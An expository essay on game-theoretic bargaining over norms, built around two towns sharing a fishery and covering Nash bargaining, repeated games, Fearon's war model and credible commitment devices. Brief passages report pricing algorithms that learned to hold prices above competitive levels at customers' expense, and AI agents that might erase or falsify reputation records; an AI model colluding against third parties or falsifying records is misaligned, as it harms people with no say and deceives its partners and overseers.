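# Bargaining over Norms: Credible Commitments, Value Reports and Universalised Decision Procedures

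## What does it mean to bargain over a norm, and what does game theory offer to begin with?

Bargaining over norms is negotiation about rules for how the parties will treat one another in a series of future cases, many of which they cannot foresee. Examples include states writing a fisheries treaty and housemates drawing up a cleaning rota. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry notes in its definition that such choices may produce an outcome nobody intended.

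Suppose two towns, Ashby and Brant, fish the same lake from opposite shores. If both fish as hard as they can, the stock shrinks and both lose. Holding back leaves more fish to catch, but the towns then have to decide how much each gets.

### Deals, norms and institutions

If the towns agree that this season Ashby will land 6 tonnes and Brant 4, they have made a deal, which covers one case and lapses when the season ends. If they agree instead that every year Ashby may take 60% of the catch the lake can sustain, and that nobody fishes during spawning, they have a norm, which is a shared rule that governs many future cases. If they also set up a lake council that counts the fish, inspects the boats, fines offenders and can amend the rule, they have an institution, which is a standing arrangement of roles and powers that makes norms and enforces them.

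*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts the same cases by how far the parties' interests agree. When interests coincide, as they do over which side of the road to drive on, a convention is enough because nobody gains by breaking it. When interests partly conflict, people reinforce the pattern with approval and punishment, and the paper calls the result a norm. The lake rule is also a norm in this sense, because each town would like to take more than its share.

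Many norms, including some harmful ones, arise without anyone bargaining over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) entry likens a society's norms to a grammar, which nobody designed. But people who share a fishery or a canal often make their rules deliberately, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting such cases. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) describes working rules as shared understandings of what each person must, may or may not do, backed by penalties. These rules sometimes drift, and sometimes the people who live under them meet to change them. Ostrom's main finding, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her award, was that users often manage common property surprisingly well under rules they make and enforce themselves. She did not think this always worked better than privatisation or state regulation.

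A norm saves people from bargaining over the same question again and again. In 1959 the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley considered two people who want to act together but prefer different plans. They can threaten and coax each other every time the question comes up, or they can agree once to take turns. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues build a theory of moral psychology on the same idea: people lack the resources to negotiate every encounter, so they settle on standards they can reuse.

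A reusable rule brings this saving, but it will fit some cases badly. In a terrible year with only 4 tonnes to share, Ashby's six-tenths would be 2.4 tonnes. If its bigger boats could land 3 tonnes by ignoring the rule, keeping to it would leave Ashby 0.6 tonnes worse off that year, even if the rule benefits Ashby greatly over a decade. Ashby would reject this split as a one-season deal, but it has already accepted it by agreeing to the norm.

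AI agents now face similar choices. The coding agents in *SCARCE* (2026) bargain in private channels over their places in a running order. They offer information in exchange for a better slot, renegotiate the order when it proves unworkable, and can converge on norms.

### Two small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome, all things considered. If Ashby cares about Brant's welfare, Ashby's payoffs already reflect that concern.

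Suppose each town must choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to a modest catch (cooperate) or overfish (defect). Ashby's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Brant cooperates | Brant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ashby defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor separately tempts two prisoners to confess. If Brant cooperates, Ashby gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Brant defects, Ashby gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action does better whatever the other player does. Brant faces the same payoffs, so both towns defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

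Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither town can make that move by itself.

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, the players did not settle into steady defection, and Flood and Dresher seem to have thought this was evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round. He also described the strategy now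 known as GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

GRIM matters here because a norm covers many rounds. Suppose that after each season there is a probability *p* that another will follow. If both towns play GRIM, each gets 3 per season, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A town that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later season, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Sticking with GRIM is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever *p* is one half or more. So repetition can make restraint an equilibrium, but permanent defection remains one too, and this calculation does not determine which one the towns are in.

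The other game is Chicken, named after the contest in which drivers race towards each other to see who will swerve. On opening day, both fleets head for the only rich bay, which has room for one. A fleet dares by going in regardless and swerves by holding back.

| | Brant dares | Brant swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Ashby swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates the other, because Ashby does best to swerve if Brant dares and to dare if Brant swerves. This gives two Nash equilibria in which neither fleet randomises, and each town wins in one of them. In a third equilibrium, each fleet dares with probability 1/6. Each fleet's expected payoff is then about 2.67, and they collide on average once in 36 seasons.

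Pareto improvements give less guidance here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other three outcomes are all Pareto improvements on a collision, but none of them is a Pareto improvement on another. Both towns want to avoid a collision, but they disagree about how to rank the other outcomes. Each town would gain if it could convince the other that it was unable to turn back.

Under a norm of taking turns in the bay, each town averages 3, as much as if both always held back, and neither gains in any single season by breaking the rule. The fleet whose turn it is already gets 5, and the waiting fleet would only cause a collision. A norm under which both always hold back is less stable, because each town could then get 5 by breaking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, taking turns at overfishing is worse than steady restraint, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3.

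### The bargaining problem

Both games offer only a few outcomes, but real towns could divide the catch in almost any way and need some method of choosing. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by collaborating in more than one way and asked what each should expect to get. He assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences.

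Two things describe the problem. One is the set of possible agreements, each written as a pair of utilities, which are numbers for how much each party values it. The other is the disagreement point, what each party gets if there is no agreement. Nash's method was to state some conditions that any sensible solution should meet and see what was left. In plain words:

1. The parties leave nothing on the table. If another possible agreement would be better for both, they do not settle for this one.
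2. If the situation looks exactly the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
3. The units are irrelevant. Doubling all of Brant's utility numbers changes nothing real, so it should not change the agreement.
4. Taking away options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference to what they choose.

The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, we set the disagreement point at zero and rescale the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product sits at (1, 1), which the third condition allows. Every other possible agreement then has utilities that add up to at most 2, since otherwise some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a larger product. We can therefore take a bigger, symmetric set that contains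 all the original agreements and in which utilities still add up to at most 2. The first two conditions require the rule to choose (1, 1) from this bigger set. Because (1, 1) also belongs to the original set, the fourth condition requires the rule to choose it there too.

Here is the lake version. With coordination the lake yields 10 tonnes a season. If talks fail, the fleets get in each other's way, and Ashby lands 3 tonnes and Brant 1. Utility is linear, which means that each tonne is worth as much to a town as the one before. If Ashby gets *x* tonnes under the agreement, the product of the gains is

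(*x* − 3)(10 − *x* − 1) = (*x* − 3)(9 − *x*),

and this is largest at *x* = 6. Ashby gets 6 tonnes and Brant 4. Each gains 3 tonnes over its fallback, for a product of 9, whereas an even split would give gains of 2 and 4 and a product of 8. There is a shortcut when utility is linear: set aside the 4 tonnes of fallbacks, halve the remaining 6, and add each town's fallback back on.

Ashby's whole advantage therefore comes from the disagreement point. If Brant bought better boats and raised its fallback to 3, the split would be 5 and 5. A town gains half a tonne in the agreement for each tonne it adds to its own fallback or takes off its neighbour's. Threats come into bargaining because a town can gain by making failure worse for the other side.

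The Nobel Prize account of Ostrom's work describes a similar case on irrigation systems in Nepal. The old dams of stone, mud and trees needed constant repair, so farmers at the head of a canal depended on the labour of farmers at the tail. The government and foreign donors then built durable dams of concrete and steel. The head-end farmers no longer needed the help, so their fallback in bargaining improved and they could take a disproportionate share of the water. Total crop yields were often higher around the primitive dams.

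The Nash solution also differs from maximising total benefit. Levine and colleagues give the case of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Total benefit is greatest if the second person takes all ten, but the first would never agree. If neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives them five tokens each. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people dividing resources come close to the Nash split and consider it fair. These results are encouraging for the theory, but dividing a known prize between two people differs greatly from negotiating a treaty between two governments.

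The fourth condition is the doubtful one. Suppose Brant's ice house holds only 4 tonnes, so Brant can never use more. The Nash solution stays at 6 and 4, since that split is still possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four axioms and also reached a unique solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. Ashby could have gained at most 6 tonnes, with Brant held to its fallback of 1, and Brant could have gained at most 3. Their solution therefore gives Ashby 4 of the 6 spare tonnes and Brant 2, for totals of 7 and 3. I don't think either answer is a mistake, which is awkward because two reasonable towns could start bargaining with different theories of the right split.

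The same mathematics applies when the parties are bargaining over norms instead of dividing fish. They compare possible rules and work out what each party can expect from living under each one. The disagreement point is what each can expect without a rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is 1 each. The norm of mutual restraint gives them 3 each and is the Nash solution.

When a rule has several clauses, the parties can also trade one clause for another. In an example of Nash's, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. The pen, toy and knife are each worth far more to Bill than to Jack, and the book is worth twice as much to Jack as to Bill. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Towns can trade clauses of a fishing code in the same way if one cares more about net sizes and another cares more about closed seasons.

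All this assumes that the towns know each other's values and will keep their agreements, which real negotiators often cannot assume. Without those guarantees, they need three abilities. The first is to report commitments and values in a way that gives others good reason to believe them. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a player can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then does best by cooperating. But some such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code, a difficulty that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI agents, which may come to negotiate contracts and conduct diplomacy, could make commitments based on their values instead. The second ability is to model others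 as bound by commitments, and so to predict the behaviour of a counterpart that will not recalculate its advantage at every step. The third is to universalise a decision procedure by asking what would happen if all the relevant parties chose by the same rule. Two towns that did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma would compare only the payoffs of 3 and 1, because a town can get 5 only if the two choose differently.

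## Why are the standard tools not enough for negotiating norms and institutions?

In a single season, mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium, because either town could gain by overfishing while the other holds back. An analyst who considers only equilibria must therefore rule out an outcome that both towns would gladly agree to.

Cooperative game theory avoids this result by assuming that players can make binding agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* entry places Nash's work on bargaining in this branch. The approach suits problems where people can rely on an outside authority to enforce what they agree, such as a deal between two firms that can go to court. It is less useful to towns that are still deciding whether to have a lake council, because enforcement is part of what they are bargaining over.

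### Repetition as a substitute for enforcement

The usual reply is that the towns will meet again next year. GRIM, which threatens to overfish forever after a breach, makes restraint an equilibrium when the chance of another season is at least one half. The same threshold applies to the discount factor δ, the weight a town gives to next season's payoff relative to this season's. This weight reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next season. The threshold rises with the gain from overfishing alone. If a lone overfisher got 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 3/4.

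The threat is believable because once both towns expect permanent overfishing, neither can gain by holding back alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate a similar but general result by James Friedman. If an outcome gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium.

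So repetition can partly replace a court, but only under conditions that a new norm may not meet. Suppose both towns know that someone will drain the lake after twenty seasons. In season twenty there is no future cooperation to protect, so both overfish. Since they will overfish then whatever happens, they have no reason to hold back in season nineteen either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. The argument is doubtful as a prediction, since Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often seem to cooperate in long games with a known end.

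Each town also has to find out when the other has cheated. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses this problem for AI agents that trade. Lasting records would let future partners punish a cheat, but agents might erase or falsify them. In one model the paper cites, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records.

A further difficulty is that permanent overfishing after a breach hurts the victim as much as the offender, so both would gain by agreeing to start afresh. If the parties are good at negotiating and expect to reach such an agreement, the threat of permanent overfishing deters them much less.

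### Too many stable norms

Where repetition can sustain norms, it can sustain too many different ones. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the fishing game, each town's floor is 1, since a town that overfishes always gets at least that. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than its floor.

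In the basic proof, the players follow a plan that produces those payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its floor forever. The short-term gain from departing cannot make up for this if the player cares enough about the future. But punishing may hurt the punishers, who might prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games the result still holds when players must also find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment. After a breach, each player punishes the other for a set number of periods, and then both return to the plan. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

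In the fishing game, this allows a town to average anything from just over 1 to just under 4.33. Suppose the norm is a five-season cycle in which Ashby overfishes for three seasons while Brant holds back, and then both hold back for two. Ashby averages 4.2 per season and Brant 1.2. The rule is terrible for Brant, but if δ is 0.95 and both towns expect permanent overfishing after any breach, neither gains by breaking it.

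The most efficient norm isn't always the easiest to sustain. Towns that take turns overfishing average only 2.5 each, less than they would get from steady restraint, but towns too impatient for that could still take turns. A town whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 instead of 1, but the prospect of getting 5 the next season is enough to make it hold back whenever δ is at least 1/4.

In games with a known end, a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational can make cooperation worthwhile, since a player may want to keep up a reputation for cooperating. But adding this doubt doesn't narrow the choice of outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that they could recover the whole range by varying the kind of irrationality, even while keeping it as unlikely as they liked. A modeller who wants a particular norm can therefore get it by choosing which kind of irrationality to assume.

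Experiments with AI agents show a similar difference between cooperating and choosing how to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Akata and colleagues in which language models cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to act together but prefer different ways of doing it. Newer models may well do better. Hadfield and Koh also describe pricing algorithms that independently learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which is a form of cooperation at the expense of customers who had no say in it.

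Defenders of the theory can answer that they never promised a unique prediction, and that history or precedent determines which equilibrium the parties reach. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, offers an evolutionary account of where such precedents come from. Animals that share food insure one another against hunger, and Binmore argues that human fairness norms grew out of similar arrangements and help groups settle on one of many equilibria. This could explain why people from one culture often agree quickly on a split. It is less helpful when the parties have different ideas of fairness, as Ashby and Brant would if one favoured Nash's split and the other Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

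### Why parties miss deals that both prefer

Even parties who would settle for any of several good deals can fail to reach one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examined this failure between states. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Because war is costly, such splits exist whenever the prize is divisible and the leaders are not risk-seeking. The puzzle is why rational leaders would ever fight.

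Part of Fearon's answer is that each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and may gain by misrepresenting it. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They can't resolve this just by talking, because if a state's statements affect the offer it receives, it does best to say whatever brings the best offer, however weak it is. The other side therefore learns nothing from what it says. In July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

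A warning is informative if a less determined state would hesitate to give it. Mobilising troops can be such a warning, but it also raises the risk of war. Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without giving up an advantage. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If Japan had said its army was better than the Russians supposed, they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

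The other part of the answer is commitment, which matters even when neither side has secrets. In a numerical version of Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining one divide a prize worth 1 each year. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so permanent control of the prize is worth 10. A war would cost each state 1. Each has an even chance of winning today, but from next year the rising state's chance will be 0.8.

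Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each state. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave the rising state 55% and the declining state 45%, worth 5.5 and 4.5. But by next year, war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the declining state, so the rising state will be able to demand 90% of the prize from then on. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, the declining state can expect only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in total, less than the 4 it would get by fighting now. The declining state therefore attacks now, because the rising state cannot commit to keeping the 55/45 split.

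Repetition can't solve every case of this kind. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat can't deter this because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thought that money, linked concessions or lotteries could usually solve the problem. Powell (2006) argued that these are really commitment problems too, because rival claimants could draw lots, which would be much less destructive than fighting, but the loser might fight anyway. *War Is in the Error Term* criticises Fearon on different grounds, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides whether a particular dispute ends in war.

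Ordinary game theory identified these problems and suggests some remedies, so it would be odd to count them as a failure of the theory. For example, a rising state may benefit from giving away part of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of territorial "compensation". But for people negotiating a norm, finding a rule everyone prefers may be the easy part. They also need ways to bind themselves and to make their reports of their values believable, and a payoff table provides neither.

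### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose both towns rank a ban on fishing during spawning above no ban. Ashby wants to protect the stock, while Brant wants quiet water for a religious festival that falls at the same time. Then someone builds a hatchery, and fishing during spawning no longer harms the stock. Ashby loses interest in the ban, but Brant still wants it as much as before. A negotiator who knew only the towns' original rankings, which were identical, could not have predicted this change.

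Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preference is too thin a concept because it ranks one option above another without recording why. This makes it a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. That is a bigger problem for norms than for deals, because a norm has to cover cases that nobody listed. Contracts also have gaps, and Hadfield and Koh point out that people rely on shared norms to fill them.

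Utility numbers also assume that people can always weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone who can stay in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better and also deny that they are equally good. The Nash solution multiplies gains in utility, but this person's gain may have no number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages, where the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then chooses, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

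Edelman and colleagues apply the criticism to groups. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech for the sake of dignity and safety. Two opposed rankings record the disagreement but leave out the reasons, which the groups could argue about and perhaps reconcile. Shared rules also give some acts their meaning. Applause expresses appreciation because of a convention, and it seems wrong to explain it by each audience member's private enjoyment of clapping. People also often decide what to do by asking what is appropriate for someone in their role.

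Edelman and colleagues do not think that writing values down in ordinary language is enough either. An instruction to "be helpful" does not settle whether an AI system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They want "thick" models of value, which would record how values support one another and what justifies them.

Edelman and colleagues' proposal for win-win negotiation rests on thick models. AI agents would make commitments based on their values, which cover both the outcomes they care about and the norms they will follow, so that each could search more widely for terms that suit both. They would also ask whether they could justify an agreement to each party and to the institutions that would have to enforce it. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to prove that this leads to cooperation, how to check a negotiator's integrity, and how to evaluate whether an agreement is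 justifiable. They also have no protocol yet for stopping agents that falsely claim to have principles. This last gap is serious, because states can bluff about their principles just as they can about their resolve. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

The best defence of preferences is that they can express more than these examples suggest. A utility function can cover whole histories instead of single outcomes, so it can give weight to keeping a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede this, and Edelman and colleagues accept that modellers can write norms and roles into preferences. But this flexibility makes the utility function harder to learn from behaviour. A person who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have wanted to make exactly that series of purchases. The evidence fits both explanations unless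 we assume some limits on what people can plausibly value.

### The case for keeping the standard tools

Economists' general answer to most of these complaints is to include in the game anything negotiators can do. Serrano (2020) traces this research agenda, the Nash programme, to a 1953 paper by Nash. The programme aims to connect cooperative game theory, where agreements are binding, with non-cooperative game theory, where players act separately. The analyst models offers, threats and promises as explicit moves and looks for the equilibria of the larger game.

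Nash's demand game shows how this can work. Ashby demands *x* tonnes and Brant demands *y*. If the lake can supply both demands, each town gets what it asked for, and otherwise they get their fallbacks of 3 and 1. When both know that the lake yields exactly 10 tonnes, every full division that beats the fallbacks is an equilibrium, since a town that asked for more would wreck the deal. Now make them slightly unsure of the yield, and let *h*(*x* + *y*) be the probability that it covers both demands. Ashby chooses *x* to maximise (*x* − 3)*h*, and Brant chooses *y* to maximise (*y* − 1)*h*. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

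*x* − 3 = −*h*/*h*′ = *y* − 1,

so the towns gain equally. As the uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach 6 and 4, which is the Nash bargaining solution. Here a detail of the game picks out one agreement from a whole range of equilibria. The catch is that a different bargaining procedure might pick out another, and the towns may disagree about the procedure.

In *Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1*, Binmore criticises earlier attempts to bring game theory into social philosophy. He argues that if a town can bind itself to a promise, the game should include doing so as a move. Otherwise, the analyst should not assume that the town will keep a promise when it would do better by breaking it.

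In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) ran an experiment in which responders could commit before an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Responders exploited the chance to commit in advance, but less than theory predicts. Hadfield and Koh suggest a similar two-stage game for AI, in which people first choose the preferences of the agents that will bargain for them. Each person may gain from an agent that is less eager to agree, but if everyone uses one, they may lose deals that would have benefited them all.

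One branch of standard theory, mechanism design, does choose the rules. It starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. It has produced working institutions such as kidney exchanges and school-choice systems, both of which Edelman and colleagues list as preference-based designs. But a mechanism usually has a designer with the authority to impose it, whereas Ashby and Brant must design their own rules while each has a stake in the result. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite also proved a limit on what mechanisms can achieve. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain which of them values the item more, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more.

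Much of the dispute is therefore about modelling style. Suppose Ashby posts a deposit that it will lose if it overfishes. One analyst treats posting the deposit as a move in a larger game, and another treats it as a commitment that changes the original game, but both will predict the same catch. Likewise, an analyst who already knows that Brant cares about its festival can put this in a utility function or in a thick model of value, and the choice may not matter.

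A negotiator who collects only rankings of the available options, without the reasons behind them, will be unprepared when the hatchery opens, and better notation won't make up for the missing reasons. There is also disagreement about what a town will do if it has promised to limit its fishing but has posted no deposit and could overfish undetected. Binmore holds that a rational town overfishes if the payoffs already include everything it cares about. Edelman and colleagues reply that many people ask what would happen if their peers reasoned the same way, and rule out plans that would leave everyone worse off, rather than reasoning as individuals who can deviate alone. A town looking for a treaty partner would want to know whether its neighbour reasons like this, and how it could tell.

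## How can an agent make a commitment that others have reason to believe?

A commitment restricts an agent's own later choices, but in the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. In his words, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". If Brant knows that Ashby can back down, Brant can wait for it to do so.

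On opening day, both fleets head for the same small bay in a game of Chicken. If Ashby's crews lash their rudders straight while Brant's crews are watching, Brant can get −9 by daring or 1 by swerving, so it swerves and Ashby gets 5. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), credited Schelling with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options.

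The trick works only if Brant sees the lashed rudders before it makes its own choice. If both fleets lash their rudders at the same moment, they collide. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), even slight noise in what the second mover observes can eliminate the first mover's advantage. Suppose mist causes Brant's lookout to misread the rudders one time in a hundred. If Brant is certain beforehand that Ashby will swerve, it attributes any report of lashed rudders to the mist and dares anyway. Ashby, expecting this, does best to swerve. The argument holds only if Brant is completely certain, though. If Brant had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of Ashby lashing its rudders, a report of lashed rudders would raise that to about 92%, and Brant would swerve.

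The historical support for Schelling's theory is open to dispute. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) accuses him of misrepresenting the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, two cases he used to justify his approach. This criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of Chicken, but that arithmetic can't show that governments in a crisis notice and believe each other's commitments.

### Threats, promises and delegation

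A threat is a commitment to harm the other side if it acts in a certain way, and a promise is a commitment to do something the other side wants. Both need some kind of binding, because the speaker may later prefer not to follow through. Ashby might threaten to overfish for ten years if Brant fishes during spawning, but carrying out the threat would hurt Ashby too. If Ashby instead promises to hold back, keeping its word means giving up the 2 extra units it could have had by overfishing. Ashby loses nothing if the threat works, because it never has to carry it out, but it still has to give up the 2 units if the promise works. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) also mentions Steven Brams's distinction between deterrent threats, which aim to prevent an action, and compellent threats, which aim to bring one about.

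A town can also commit by handing its choice to someone else, with orders that the town cannot later change. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, count lawyers, salespeople and sports agents as commitment devices of this kind. They suggest that even the short menu on an airline's website commits the airline not to discuss certain options.

Lashing the rudders is an unconditional commitment, which does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ashby binds itself to hold back whatever happens, Brant can choose between payoffs of 3 and 5 and will take 5. Ashby needs a promise that applies only if Brant holds back too. Dafoe and colleagues observe that unconditional commitments are easier to make, since an agent need only take a step that is hard to reverse, while a conditional commitment binds it to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They think most conditional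 commitment devices in society are probably multilateral, meaning they take effect only once several parties have consented.

### What others can check

*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) notes that the device behind a credible commitment is typically some earlier step that makes going back on it extremely costly. A deposit is a simple example. Suppose each town leaves a deposit of *D* with a bank, which keeps the deposit of any town that overfishes. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes:

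| | Brant cooperates | Brant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *D* |
| Ashby defects | 5 − *D*, 0 | 1 − *D*, 1 − *D* |

If Brant cooperates, Ashby does better by cooperating when 3 > 5 − *D*, or *D* > 2. If Brant defects, Ashby does better by cooperating when 0 > 1 − *D*, or *D* > 1. Any deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. A smaller deposit may only create a different problem. With a deposit of 1.5, each town does better by overfishing if the other holds back and by holding back if the other overfishes, which is a version of Chicken.

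The bank also has to find out who overfished. Suppose it catches an overfisher with probability *q* and wrongly penalises an honest town with probability *f*. Overfishing then raises a town's expected loss by only (*q* − *f*)*D*, so the deposit must be above 2/(*q* − *f*). If the bank catches half of all overfishing and wrongly penalises honest towns one time in ten, the deposit must be above 5, and an honest town loses on average about 0.5 a season to the bank's mistakes. A bank that keeps forfeited deposits also has a motive to penalise honest towns.

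Neither town would want to post a deposit alone. If only Ashby posted one, it would hold back while Brant overfished, and Ashby would get 0. The bank should therefore return each town's deposit unless the other town posts one too.

When a commitment takes the form of a contract, a court checks whether the parties did what they agreed to in writing. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that contracts have incomplete terms and are costly to enforce. A firm that relies on a confidentiality agreement, for example, has to pay for monitoring and then sue after the secret is out. States often have no court above them with enough power to punish them.

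Reputation relies on future partners to check whether an agent keeps its commitments. Like GRIM, it works poorly when records are unreliable or agents care little about the future. It can also reward the wrong behaviour, because a negotiator known for never giving way has a reason to hold out to protect that reputation. Schlegel and Sun cite research in which such reputations sustain wasteful delays.

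When a town delegates, its neighbour must check what orders the delegate has and whether the town can change them. Ashby could show Brant a letter ordering its captain to dare, then radio the captain to swerve if Brant doesn't. Economists have disagreed about whether delegation has any effect when the other side cannot observe it. Kalai and colleagues report that Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that such delegation could not really change the equilibrium of a game. Fershtman and Kalai replied in 1993 that it could change payoffs drastically if one considers only equilibria in which players would carry out their threats.

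If the delegate is a computer program, the other side may be able to read its instructions in full, but must still check that this is the program running. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce cryptographic proof of which code is running inside it. Schlegel and Sun report that on Nvidia's Hopper chips this protection slows computation by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for large language models. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring the timing of memory operations and exploiting the way processors run instructions in advance. The proof also establishes only which program is running, so a counterpart might know which neural network it faces and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

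Schlegel and Sun are interested in this hardware because it lets an agent commit to forgetting, which people cannot do. An agent inside the sealed area could inspect a secret that is for sale and provably delete it if no sale followed. An agent that had provably forgotten earlier offers could not hold out to protect a reputation based on them.

### Giving up one's own actions

Game theorists usually model commitment by adding a stage before the game. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) lets players first discard some of their strategies and then play with the rest. When Ashby lashes its rudders, it discards the strategy of swerving and is left only with daring.

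Players often do better by keeping several actions available than by committing to just one. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two-player games in which each player's action is a number, such as a tax rate, and players can commit to a narrower range of numbers. A candidate makes this kind of commitment by promising not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage, as do states that sign treaties setting limits instead of prescribing exact conduct. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) explains that players in such models keep more than one action so that they can credibly threaten anyone who departs from the plan.

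A version of the fishing problem shows how much this can achieve. Two towns each choose how many boats to send, and each boat catches 24 minus the total number of boats on the lake. If a town sends *x* boats and its neighbour sends *y*, the town lands *x*(24 − *x* − *y*), which is largest when *x* is half of 24 − *y*. In equilibrium each town sends 8 boats and lands 64, although each would land 72 if both sent 6.

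Suppose the towns try to reach this better outcome by limiting their own fleets. If Brant sends 6 boats, Ashby would like to send 9, so Ashby will send 6 only if it has ruled out sending more. But once Ashby has done that, Brant does best to leave its own fleet unrestricted and send 9. Brant then lands 81 and Ashby 54. The towns therefore cannot reach the outcome of 72 each just by restricting their own choices. Bade and colleagues proved more generally that the outcomes players can reach through such commitments are almost never efficient, though in some games they are better for both players than the original equilibrium. Making the commitments in several small steps doesn't make any more outcomes reachable.

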